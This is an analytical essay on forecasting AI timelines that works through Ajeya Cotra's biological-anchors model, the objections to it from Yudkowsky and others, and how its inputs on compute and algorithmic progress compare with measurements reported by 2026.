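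It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning adds to pre-training. Cheng and colleagues gave a model 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, with 16 attempts at each question both times. The average number of methods it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that training mostly made it favour methods it already had. But 12.7% of its later answers used a method that had not appeared in its 16 earlier attempts at the same question. Those methods might have appeared in a larger sample, so this does not prove that the model learned anything new. The difference matters to forecasters because, if reinforcement learning only selects among existing methods, pre-training limits how much it can improve a model.

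### Computation at answering time

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare the gains from giving a reasoning model more computation at answering time with the gains from more reinforcement learning. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much computation at answering time raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

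Companies could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole training cost by 5.5. Ord therefore expected the low-cost gains to end after perhaps one or two more steps, leaving answering-time compute as the main way to improve performance with more compute. This would change the economics, since a company pays to train a model once but pays for answering-time compute whenever someone uses it.

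Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that computation at answering time often gives the better return, but finds the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. The figure rests on a few points from one company's charts, and better training methods can make the curve much steeper. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that once a model first reaches a given level of ability, the cost of that ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

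Epoch AI's reply is persuasive about cost but does not refute all of Ord's argument. If a new ability is enormously expensive when it first appears and becomes affordable two years later, forecasts of its first appearance and of its economic effects will differ by two years. Computation at answering time therefore makes the choice of milestone more important.

Using more computation at answering time also blurs the line between running a model and training one. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a company can use this computation either to serve customers or as part of further training. A model that thinks for a long time can produce worked solutions from which a cheaper model then learns. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model to generate attempts. Counting only the final model's own training leaves out computation that helped to produce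 it.

### What a training budget leaves out

Each earlier GPT model had used more training compute than the last, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5. By Epoch AI's rough figures, new methods for training a model after pre-training could match the results of $200 million of pre-training with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of further training. OpenAI could not quickly apply these methods at a larger scale because that would have taken more experiments, suitable problems and time than it had.

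The best models therefore no longer came from the largest training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have given a factor of 56. Performance still improved faster than before. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. A forecast that converted training compute into ability at the old rate would have missed this acceleration.

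Epoch AI expected training compute to resume its growth once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the budget. But even a complete count of the final run leaves out most of the computation a company uses to develop a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year.

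Most of the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Researchers use the experiments to find better training methods, so part of the compute budget now goes to the search for better software, which earlier forecasters treated separately from hardware. A company that learns from its competitors' results can skip some of this search. Building a model for the first time may therefore take many times the compute used in its final training run, while a later company could build a similar one with much less.

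## Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast from biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a mind, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer would be fast enough to run one. Her milestone was transformative AI (TAI) in the form of a single trained model running in many copies. She wrote the report as a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

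Cotra took an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution to mean economic growth of roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. A model could cause this by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering so well that other powerful technologies followed within a couple of years. Either way, it would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does, because no set of training examples could cover every job or every future discovery. Much of the cost in her forecast comes from training a model to have this ability.

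In Cotra's forecast, the training run itself produces the software. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes the method as estimating when it will be affordable to train a model, by fairly crude trial and error, to do the hardest tasks humans can do. The forecast still assumes that trial and error would work on a large enough scale, but Cotra could estimate what that would cost and how likely it was.

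Cotra first estimated how much computation researchers would need for the training run using 2020 methods, if they had two to five years to set it up. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much, allowing for cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra estimated the training compute of a brain-sized network with this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

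F is the computation the model does per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second. A language model processes three or four words of text in a subjective second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^0.8 is the number of training examples, where K is a constant. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that each example takes.

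For F, Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain by ten, because she expected artificial networks to be less efficient than brains. Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Cotra estimated the number of parameters from existing networks, which typically do between 1 and 100 operations per parameter for each input. She inferred from human reading speeds and reaction times that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Each parameter would therefore account for 0.1 to 1,000 operations a second, and a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She expected researchers to keep the number down, since smaller models need less data, and settled on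 about 3 × 10¹⁴. This is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

Larger models need more examples. From theory and past training runs, she estimated that the number grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, which is why P has an exponent of 0.8. One of her worked examples uses K = 1,700, which for the brain-sized model gives

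1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples

or about two per parameter.

Any error in the brain estimate becomes almost twice as large, in orders of magnitude, in the estimate of training compute. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith thought, the model needs ten times the computation per second and ten times the parameters, which raises the number of examples by a factor of 10^0.8. Training compute then rises about 63-fold. Carlsmith's main range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, which becomes a factor of about 16 million in training compute.

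### Horizon length

Horizon length is how much experience a model needs before it gets feedback on whether what it did was good. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, so its horizon is about a second. A model that handles customer service calls might have to wait until the end of a call, usually a few minutes. To train a model to master new video games quickly, researchers would have to let it play for perhaps an hour before they could tell whether one version learned faster than another. An hour-long example takes 3,600 times as much computation as a one-second example.

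Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

Her argument for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently machines learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while human professionals train for a few years. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. The standard training algorithm had not become much more efficient in decades. Cotra therefore thought researchers would have to use it to train a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning.

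Evolution seems to have done something similar with animals. Whether one brain learned better than another could take most of an animal's life to become clear, so Cotra took the length of a generation, months or years, as a natural first guess for the horizon. She imagined a population of AI agents competing and cooperating in simulated worlds. Each episode would last several subjective years but run much faster than real time.

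She also gave several reasons why a much shorter horizon might be enough. A human supervisor can reward a promising step without waiting for the outcome, much as adults praise children for doing their homework. A model can build a long argument from short steps it learned separately. Long-term skills may need relatively few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 learned with a horizon of about two minutes, in games that take about twenty minutes. It won largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

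A real training run would probably mix examples of many lengths, and their average length depends heavily on the mixture. In one simple model, a share q of the examples take one second, the same share of the remainder take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years, roughly 150,000 times as long, if q is 0.2. Nobody had measured anything like q for a transformative task.

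Cotra had to explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. She estimated that a model able to learn new video games as fast as a person would need about 3 billion parameters and a one-hour horizon. Training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million, far more than such a model was worth. The high cost explains why nobody had built one, but it is not evidence that the training would have worked.

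### The six anchors

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges, which gave her three neural network anchors. She based three more on other biological quantities. The table gives her median for each anchor, assuming 2020 methods, and the probability she assigned to that anchor.

| Anchor | Basis of the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
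| Short-horizon network | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
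| None of these is enough | | more than evolution | 10% |

Some later summaries give different figures. Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs by age 32, which is about a billion seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets and partly because evolution gives babies a head start. AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if that much computation, or a little more, could produce transformative AI, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷. This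 removed about 30% of the anchor's distribution and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

For the evolution anchor, she took the average ancestor to be about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, the total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra thought researchers could probably do better than evolution. They would not need populations as large, and they could test for intelligence directly, whereas an animal's survival also depends heavily on luck.

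The genome anchor bases a model's parameter count on the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes. Evolution produced the brain by searching among genomes rather than adjusting every synapse, and if researchers could search in a similarly compact way, training would need far fewer examples. But a model with so few parameters would have to do millions of operations per parameter every second, unlike any network in use, and Cotra doubted that anyone could design one quickly. She found the anchor more plausible as a rough guide to how much of an ordinary network's training would need a long horizon. Even on that reading, she estimated that a model that learned new video games quickly would have cost only two or three million dollars, and nobody had built one.

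Cotra set the weights by judgement. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, though she could see how someone might put it as low as a third. She gave a 10% chance that even evolution's computation would be too little. She thought 25% was defensible here but could not see a case for 50%. When she turned the requirements into dates, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if evolution's computation was not enough.

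### What a developer could afford

Cotra combined the falling price of computation with growth in spending and progress in algorithms. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts on her model, explains that each of the three curves grows at a steady rate and then levels off.

- **Price-performance.** A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. The amount doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after about six orders of magnitude.
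- **Willingness to spend.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country, which grows by 3% a year.
- **Algorithmic progress.** The requirement halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

She forecast much slower hardware progress than Kurzweil's yearly doubling. As a check, she listed possible sources of improvement over about twenty years. More efficient transistors could contribute a factor of three, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of six. Savings in development, pricing and production could each contribute a factor of two. Multiplied together, these give a 144-fold improvement, about the same as doubling every 2.8 years.

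Cotra based her spending limit on past national projects. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost around 0.5% of US GDP for about four years. She expected AI to be more valuable economically and strategically, so she allowed 1% for up to five years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion.

Cotra admitted, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which implied that the computation needed was halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because image recognition has simple tests that researchers can work towards directly, while nobody had a transformative model to improve.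 Progress towards such a model might also depend on separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that the size of the adjustment was a matter of judgement, and that some readers would want to adjust the rate in the other direction.

### The medium-horizon anchor, worked by hand

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight and a typical horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. With the central values, the formula gives

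10¹⁶ × (3.2 × 10⁴) × (6.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra multiplied probability distributions instead of single values and got a median training requirement of about 3 × 10³⁴ floating-point operations. At 2020 computing prices, that training run would have cost $300,000 trillion.

To find out when a developer could afford it, start with 2025. After two doublings since 2020, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the $1 billion training run has

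10⁹ × (4 × 10¹⁷) = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The requirement is 75 million times as large, a gap of about 26 doublings. For this anchor, she had algorithms halve the requirement every two years. If that progress also counts from 2025, the three curves together provide

1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.4 doublings a year

and the gap closes in just under 19 years. Spending reaches its limit shortly before then, in about 2042, which moves the date to 2044. Cotra's curves level off gradually instead of stopping abruptly, and this adds about two more years.

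With abrupt limits, the same method gives about 2037 for the short-horizon anchor, 2062 for the long-horizon anchor and 2077 for the evolution anchor. These dates are fairly close together for requirements that differ by ten orders of magnitude, because all three curves grow exponentially for decades. Later dates are more sensitive to the requirement. While all three curves are growing at full speed, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the medium-horizon date by 2.4 years. Once spending and algorithms have reached their limits, further progress comes only from cheaper hardware and economic growth, and a tenfold increase adds about 7.5 years.

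The brain estimate therefore matters more than it first seems to. The medium-horizon date moves from 2044 to about 2039 with Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, and to about 2061 with the 2 × 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil used in 2001.

### The combined forecast

Weighted together, the anchors gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Epoch AI notes that Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The median is later than the date from the hand calculation partly because each anchor covers many orders of magnitude, and the more expensive possibilities become affordable only after growth has slowed. The 10% probability reserved for requirements beyond the evolution anchor pushes the median later still.

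Astral Codex Ten reports that the median barely changes if one drops the unusual anchors and keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The supply assumptions and the choice of weights matter more. Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the resulting chances of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% on the conservative inputs and 45% on the aggressive ones, compared with 18% on her best guess.

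The brain estimate and the price-performance trend both come from Moravec's generation. The evolution anchor also has a precedent in Moravec's 2003 comparison of robots with animals, though he converted evolutionary time into years of engineering work, while Cotra counted operations. Kurzweil had used the small size of the genome to argue that engineers could understand the brain's design. Cotra used it to estimate how much information a training run would have to find.

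Cotra's main additions were the training data and the horizon, which raised the computing requirement enormously. A computer with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about ten trillion years to complete the medium-horizon training run. Growing budgets and better algorithms offset much of the increase. Cotra also gave a probability for each year instead of a single date, so readers could see how much each assumption contributed to the result and change the ones they disagreed with.

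Cotra considered only one route to transformative AI, training a single large model, so Epoch AI suggests treating her result as a soft upper bound on the arrival date by any route. She left out new kinds of hardware, such as optical computers, and outside events that might interrupt progress. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the first few years after her forecast, since regulation or other obstacles could cause delays, and too low for dates more than about 50 years away, because researchers would probably find other routes by then.

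She also assumed that developers would have suitable data and training environments. Karnofsky points out that this could be the hardest part, because a model needs a huge number of attempts at tasks such as scientific research, and developers must find a way to provide and judge them. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra considered her hardware price forecast probably the least informed part of the model. So by her own account, two of the three supply curves had little research behind them, although the forecast date depends on them as much as on the anchors.

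Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2022 she had moved her own forecast earlier, to about 2040. Modest changes to the model's inputs can produce a shift of this size. In the hand calculation, the short-horizon anchor alone gives about 2037. The medium-horizon anchor gives about 2041 if algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 16 months, as in Hernandez and Brown's study, without the model's thousandfold limit on that progress.

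## Objections to Cotra's forecast and its record after six years

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Cotra had made the same mistake as Moravec. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his long dialogue from 2021, he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Only the first of these follows a steady line that anyone can extend. In symbols, AGI becomes possible in the first year t when

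H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

H is the available computing power, K is knowledge, and R is the computing power required, which falls as knowledge grows. Moravec set R to a constant, the brain's operations per second. Cotra set it to the computation needed to train a brain-sized network and assumed this would halve every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky thought neither knew anything useful about R.

He compared the method to a forecast based on electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He expected them to use computation just as differently. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrated the objection in 2022 with an imagined Victorian scientist. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that spaceships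 will arrive in the year when ships are as big as the moon.

Holden Karnofsky, who then headed Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI systematically improved as it used more power, and if insect-like abilities had appeared at insect-like levels of power. He thought computation was the better measure. The scaling laws partly support him, but they don't show how much computation AGI needs, and Cotra had to take that figure from biology.

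Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against past AI systems. If the compute requirement halves every two or three years, a language model built without the transformer or any technique invented after 2017 should have needed only about twice the training compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to match it. A program using 2006 technology should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He plainly believed neither claim. Later measurements support him on language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard language networks before them, and estimated that at 2017 training budgets an LSTM needed about 77 times as much computation as a transformer. It cites earlier estimates of 20 to 60 times.

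### The forecast as an upper bound

Karnofsky's main defence, which he also made in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that Cotra had not assumed anyone would build AGI by training a brain-sized network. If this method would work and somebody could afford it by 2050, then somebody will probably have built AGI by that date, either that way or by a cheaper method found in the meantime. The forecast therefore gives a soft upper bound on the date of AGI. Cotra had made this argument in her report, but she treated her result as a rough central estimate because she thought other errors in the model made its probabilities too high.

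Yudkowsky had already replied in the dialogue that the bound holds only if the compute-intensive method works at all, and he suspected it would not. He guessed that the exact design of GPT-3, scaled up to what Cotra counted as human size, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky did not expect the exact design to be enough either, but he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender.

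Nobody has trained a network of the size Cotra described, so Yudkowsky's guess about the exact design remains untested. Karnofsky's looser version has done better, because the models that have since far surpassed GPT-4 are still transformers that developers first train to predict text and then train further with reinforcement learning.

The dialogue also contains a good objection to Yudkowsky's own position. If Cotra's calculation is uninformative, he cannot use it to show that her date is too late. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this. He now said that the calculation reveals very little about the date and that, separately, he expected AGI earlier because researchers keep looking for cheaper methods and knowledge rarely goes backwards. Karnofsky conceded that people with other reasons to expect AGI soon would find nothing in Cotra's report to change their minds. An upper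 bound of 2050 is useful mainly to people who expect AGI later than that or not at all.

### Always thirty years away

Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050, thirty years away, and Yudkowsky found that date suspicious. The writer Charles Platt had observed, half in jest, that people always forecast AI for about thirty years ahead. The novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be possible "within thirty years".

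Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had studied such forecasts in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using 95 predictions collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. One of their conclusions, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

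The forecasts themselves are still useful. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions. The median was 30 years ahead, as Platt had said, but individual forecasts varied widely. By Armstrong's later count, which Grace published, 36% were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 22% were for more than 75. The 10-to-25-year range accounted for 54% of forecasts by people working specifically on AGI and 27% of those by other AI researchers.

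Predictions made before 2000 put AI about as far in the future as those made after. This fits Platt's law, but the test is weak because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The six from before 1980 all put AI less than thirty years away, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The data don't support the related suspicion that people predict AI within their own lifetimes, since the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was almost zero.

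Karnofsky doubted that the law fit past forecasts well enough to count against Cotra's. He thought a trend line through those forecasts would have put hers more than thirty years ahead, and a commenter on his reply ran the regression and agreed. When the commenter excluded predictions for after 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

Even a perfect fit to the pattern would not show that Cotra was wrong. People who said "thirty years" in 2000 were predicting 2030, which may turn out to be about right. Karnofsky made this point about Moravec, whose forecast he thought impressive compared with the usual assumption that nothing like it was coming. The pattern also no longer holds. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and by February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, most dates under discussion lay between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

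### Which inputs decide the date

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the detail in Cotra's report obscured its dependence on Moore's law continuing. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any amount of it becomes affordable, even the amount performed over all of animal evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, Nostalgebraist added almost in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress also mattered and that Cotra had hardly researched it.

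The hand calculation for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which gave 2044 on her inputs, depends most on chips getting cheaper. If chip prices stop falling in 2025, the date moves to the twenty-third century. In that case, spending and algorithms both reach the limits she set for them by the mid-2040s, when training still requires more than a hundred times as much computation as the budget can buy, and after that only economic growth reduces the shortfall. If spending stops growing or algorithms stop improving instead, the date moves only to the mid-2060s.

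Alexander replied that continued hardware progress was one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. The comparison understates the objection, because slower chip progress is much more likely than a meteor strike. But relying heavily on a trend is a fault only if the trend is unlikely to continue, and hardware progress did continue.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about several of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their median answers into Cotra's model and leaves its compute requirements unchanged.

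| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| That cost then doubles every | 2.5 years on average | 8.4 years |
| Computation required halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters' forecast of slower growth in spending delayed the date most, but it was too low. By 2023, companies had already spent more on a single training run than the superforecasters expected for 2024. They expected faster progress than Cotra only in algorithms, though they had answered a narrower question about image classification. Their disagreement with Cotra also went beyond her inputs. With their figures, her model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they gave less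 than 4%.

Alexander's experiment with the model in 2022 makes the forecast date look more stable than it is. Astral Codex Ten reports that he changed the anchors' weights and four other inputs, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But he had assumed faster progress in algorithms, a slower fall in chip prices and a spending limit one-tenth as high, so his changes partly cancelled out.

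### The record by 2026

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten and compared its inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices but had left out the growing length of training runs. Her forecast for the largest training run in 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, comes to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of that year, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast was very close for a quantity that had to grow more than a thousandfold in five years.

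The large error was in how fast algorithms would improve. Alexander gives Cotra's rate as 1.3× a year and the measured rate as 3×. Combined with 3.6× annual growth in real compute, the measured rate meant that effective compute was growing 10.7× a year.

He also writes that the older models expected growth of 3.6× a year in total, which is too high. Cotra had price-performance doubling every 2.5 years and spending every two years from 2025 onwards. With his figure for algorithms, her yearly growth is

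1.32 × 1.41 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4

or 2.6 if algorithms halve the requirement every two years. Alexander took his figures from a 2025 re-run of Tom Davidson's later model, and that analysis gives about 2.5 for the original version. Since 3.6 is also Alexander's figure for the measured growth in real compute, he may simply have copied the wrong number. The correction makes the old forecast look worse. If the measured rate continues from 2025 to 2030, effective compute will end up about 1,400 times higher than growth of 2.5× a year would have made it, compared with 230 times for growth of 3.6×.

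Alexander traces the error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress to Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found a halving time of 16 months, or an improvement of 1.7× a year. He explains that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on tasks at the limit of what AI can do. Cotra expected the opposite, so she chose an even slower rate than the study's. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for roughly 30% of the gap between her 1.3× a year and 3× a year, and the study's own rate accounts for the rest.

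Alexander concludes that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, but that is true only if Cotra's cap on the total gain from algorithms is also removed. He doesn't mention the cap, which was a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. At 3× a year, algorithms would reach it in a little over six years and then stop improving.

| Inputs for the medium-horizon anchor | Date |
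|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year, up to a thousandfold | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year from 2020, without a limit | 2032 |
| The same, and effective compute grows 10.7× a year from 2025 | 2030 |

With the cap, the faster rate moves the date by less than a year, because Cotra's slower rate of algorithmic progress would have produced almost all of the same gain by 2044. Without the cap, the date moves to the early 2030s. The last row and the re-run of Davidson's model both give 2030.

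A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had got algorithms right she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. As evidence, the commenter noted that her 2022 update moved in the same direction as general opinion, although she attributed it mainly to further thought and discussion. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because the image-classifier study was the only one of its kind she could have used. She did choose how much to slow the study's rate and where to set the cap. But applying the study's own rate from 2020 with no cap would still have given a medium-horizon date of about 2039, or 2041 if algorithmic progress counts only from 2025, so the available evidence did not point to 2030.

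Cotra should have spread her probabilities over a wider range of dates. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whom Alexander quotes, pointed out that her model used single fixed values for the rates at which chip prices fall and algorithms improve. She gave the computing requirements a range of many orders of magnitude but allowed almost no uncertainty in these rates, so her model put less than a 10% chance on a date as early as today's median forecast.

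### Whether the paradigm changed

Yudkowsky had expected researchers to find a fundamentally different and cheaper way to build AI if AGI took until the 2040s. Alexander judges that this had not happened by February 2026. He counts only two breaks in the trends: faster growth in training runs from about 2010, and a jump in the length of tasks AI could do from about 2024, when models began to use much more computation to produce answers. He considers the second interesting but too small to be the change Yudkowsky meant.

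This is a fair description of the technology but weak evidence against Yudkowsky. He had written that he was far less able to predict when the next paradigm would come than to predict that one would. He had also allowed that if AGI arrived as early as 2025, researchers might build it with methods they already knew.

Yudkowsky also said that even a small change within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Reasoning models probably met that condition. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that switching to them was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although each answer then costs more. Yudkowsky's own example of a possible small change was mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. He did not expect it to lead anywhere. Leading developers now use it,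 but the same paper puts the gain at only about twofold.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that Cotra's date was too late, but so far he has been mostly wrong about why. He expected AI developers to abandon the approach she modelled, but they followed something like it, much faster than she had assumed. Her model had an input for that pace, which other people could correct once measurements existed. His argument that nobody could know its correct value in 2020 still looks sound.

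### Two meanings of "horizon"

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. By early 2026 the leading models were completing tasks that take a person several hours. Alexander uses this to judge Cotra's anchors, and argues that the one based on a horizon of seconds must be wrong, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI has not arrived.

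Cotra's horizon length concerns how soon a model gets feedback in training, as Astral Codex Ten explained in 2022. A language model gets feedback on every token in pre-training, yet it may later write a program that would take a person an afternoon. The short-horizon anchor is the hypothesis that a large enough model can learn to do transformative work mostly from such quick feedback. If models trained this way succeed at long tasks, that is evidence for the anchor.

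A training run of the required size that failed to produce transformative AI would count against it. The anchor's median is 10³¹ FLOP with the methods of 2020. If algorithms have improved 3× a year for six years, a run the size of Grok 4's is now worth

5 × 10²⁶ × 3⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP

in those terms, which is still almost thirty times too small. Developers have passed the lower part of the anchor's range without producing transformative AI, but not its median.

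In reinforcement learning, a model that gets its reward only after finishing a long programming task has a longer horizon in Cotra's sense. To test her assumption, researchers would have to compare the length of the tasks a model was trained on with the length of those it can do afterwards. If models regularly manage tasks much longer than any they practised, training can rely on short horizons and will need far less compute than Cotra's central estimate.

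### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate used to correct Cotra's forecast is uncertain. It measures the fall in the computation that language models need to learn to predict text, and the computation needed for transformative AI may not fall at the same rate. Ho and colleagues' work implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1× a year. It also cites a 2025 critique by Whitfill, who argued that the larger figure may be about ten times too high because the more efficient models also tended to be trained with more computation.

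The researchers first removed newer features from a small transformer, such as better activation functions and ways of encoding word order, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most features had each saved less than half the computation. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

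The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was different because it grew with scale. It was about 8-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to a typical notable model's budget in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, it came to roughly 350-fold. The reason is that the two designs follow different scaling laws. Suppose that error falls as C⁻ᵃ with the old design and as C⁻ᵇ with the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The new design then matches the old one's result with f(C) times less computation, where

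f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If a is 0.06 and b is 0.09, for example, the new design's advantage f grows as the cube root of the budget C. A thousandfold increase in the budget then makes the advantage ten times larger without any new invention.

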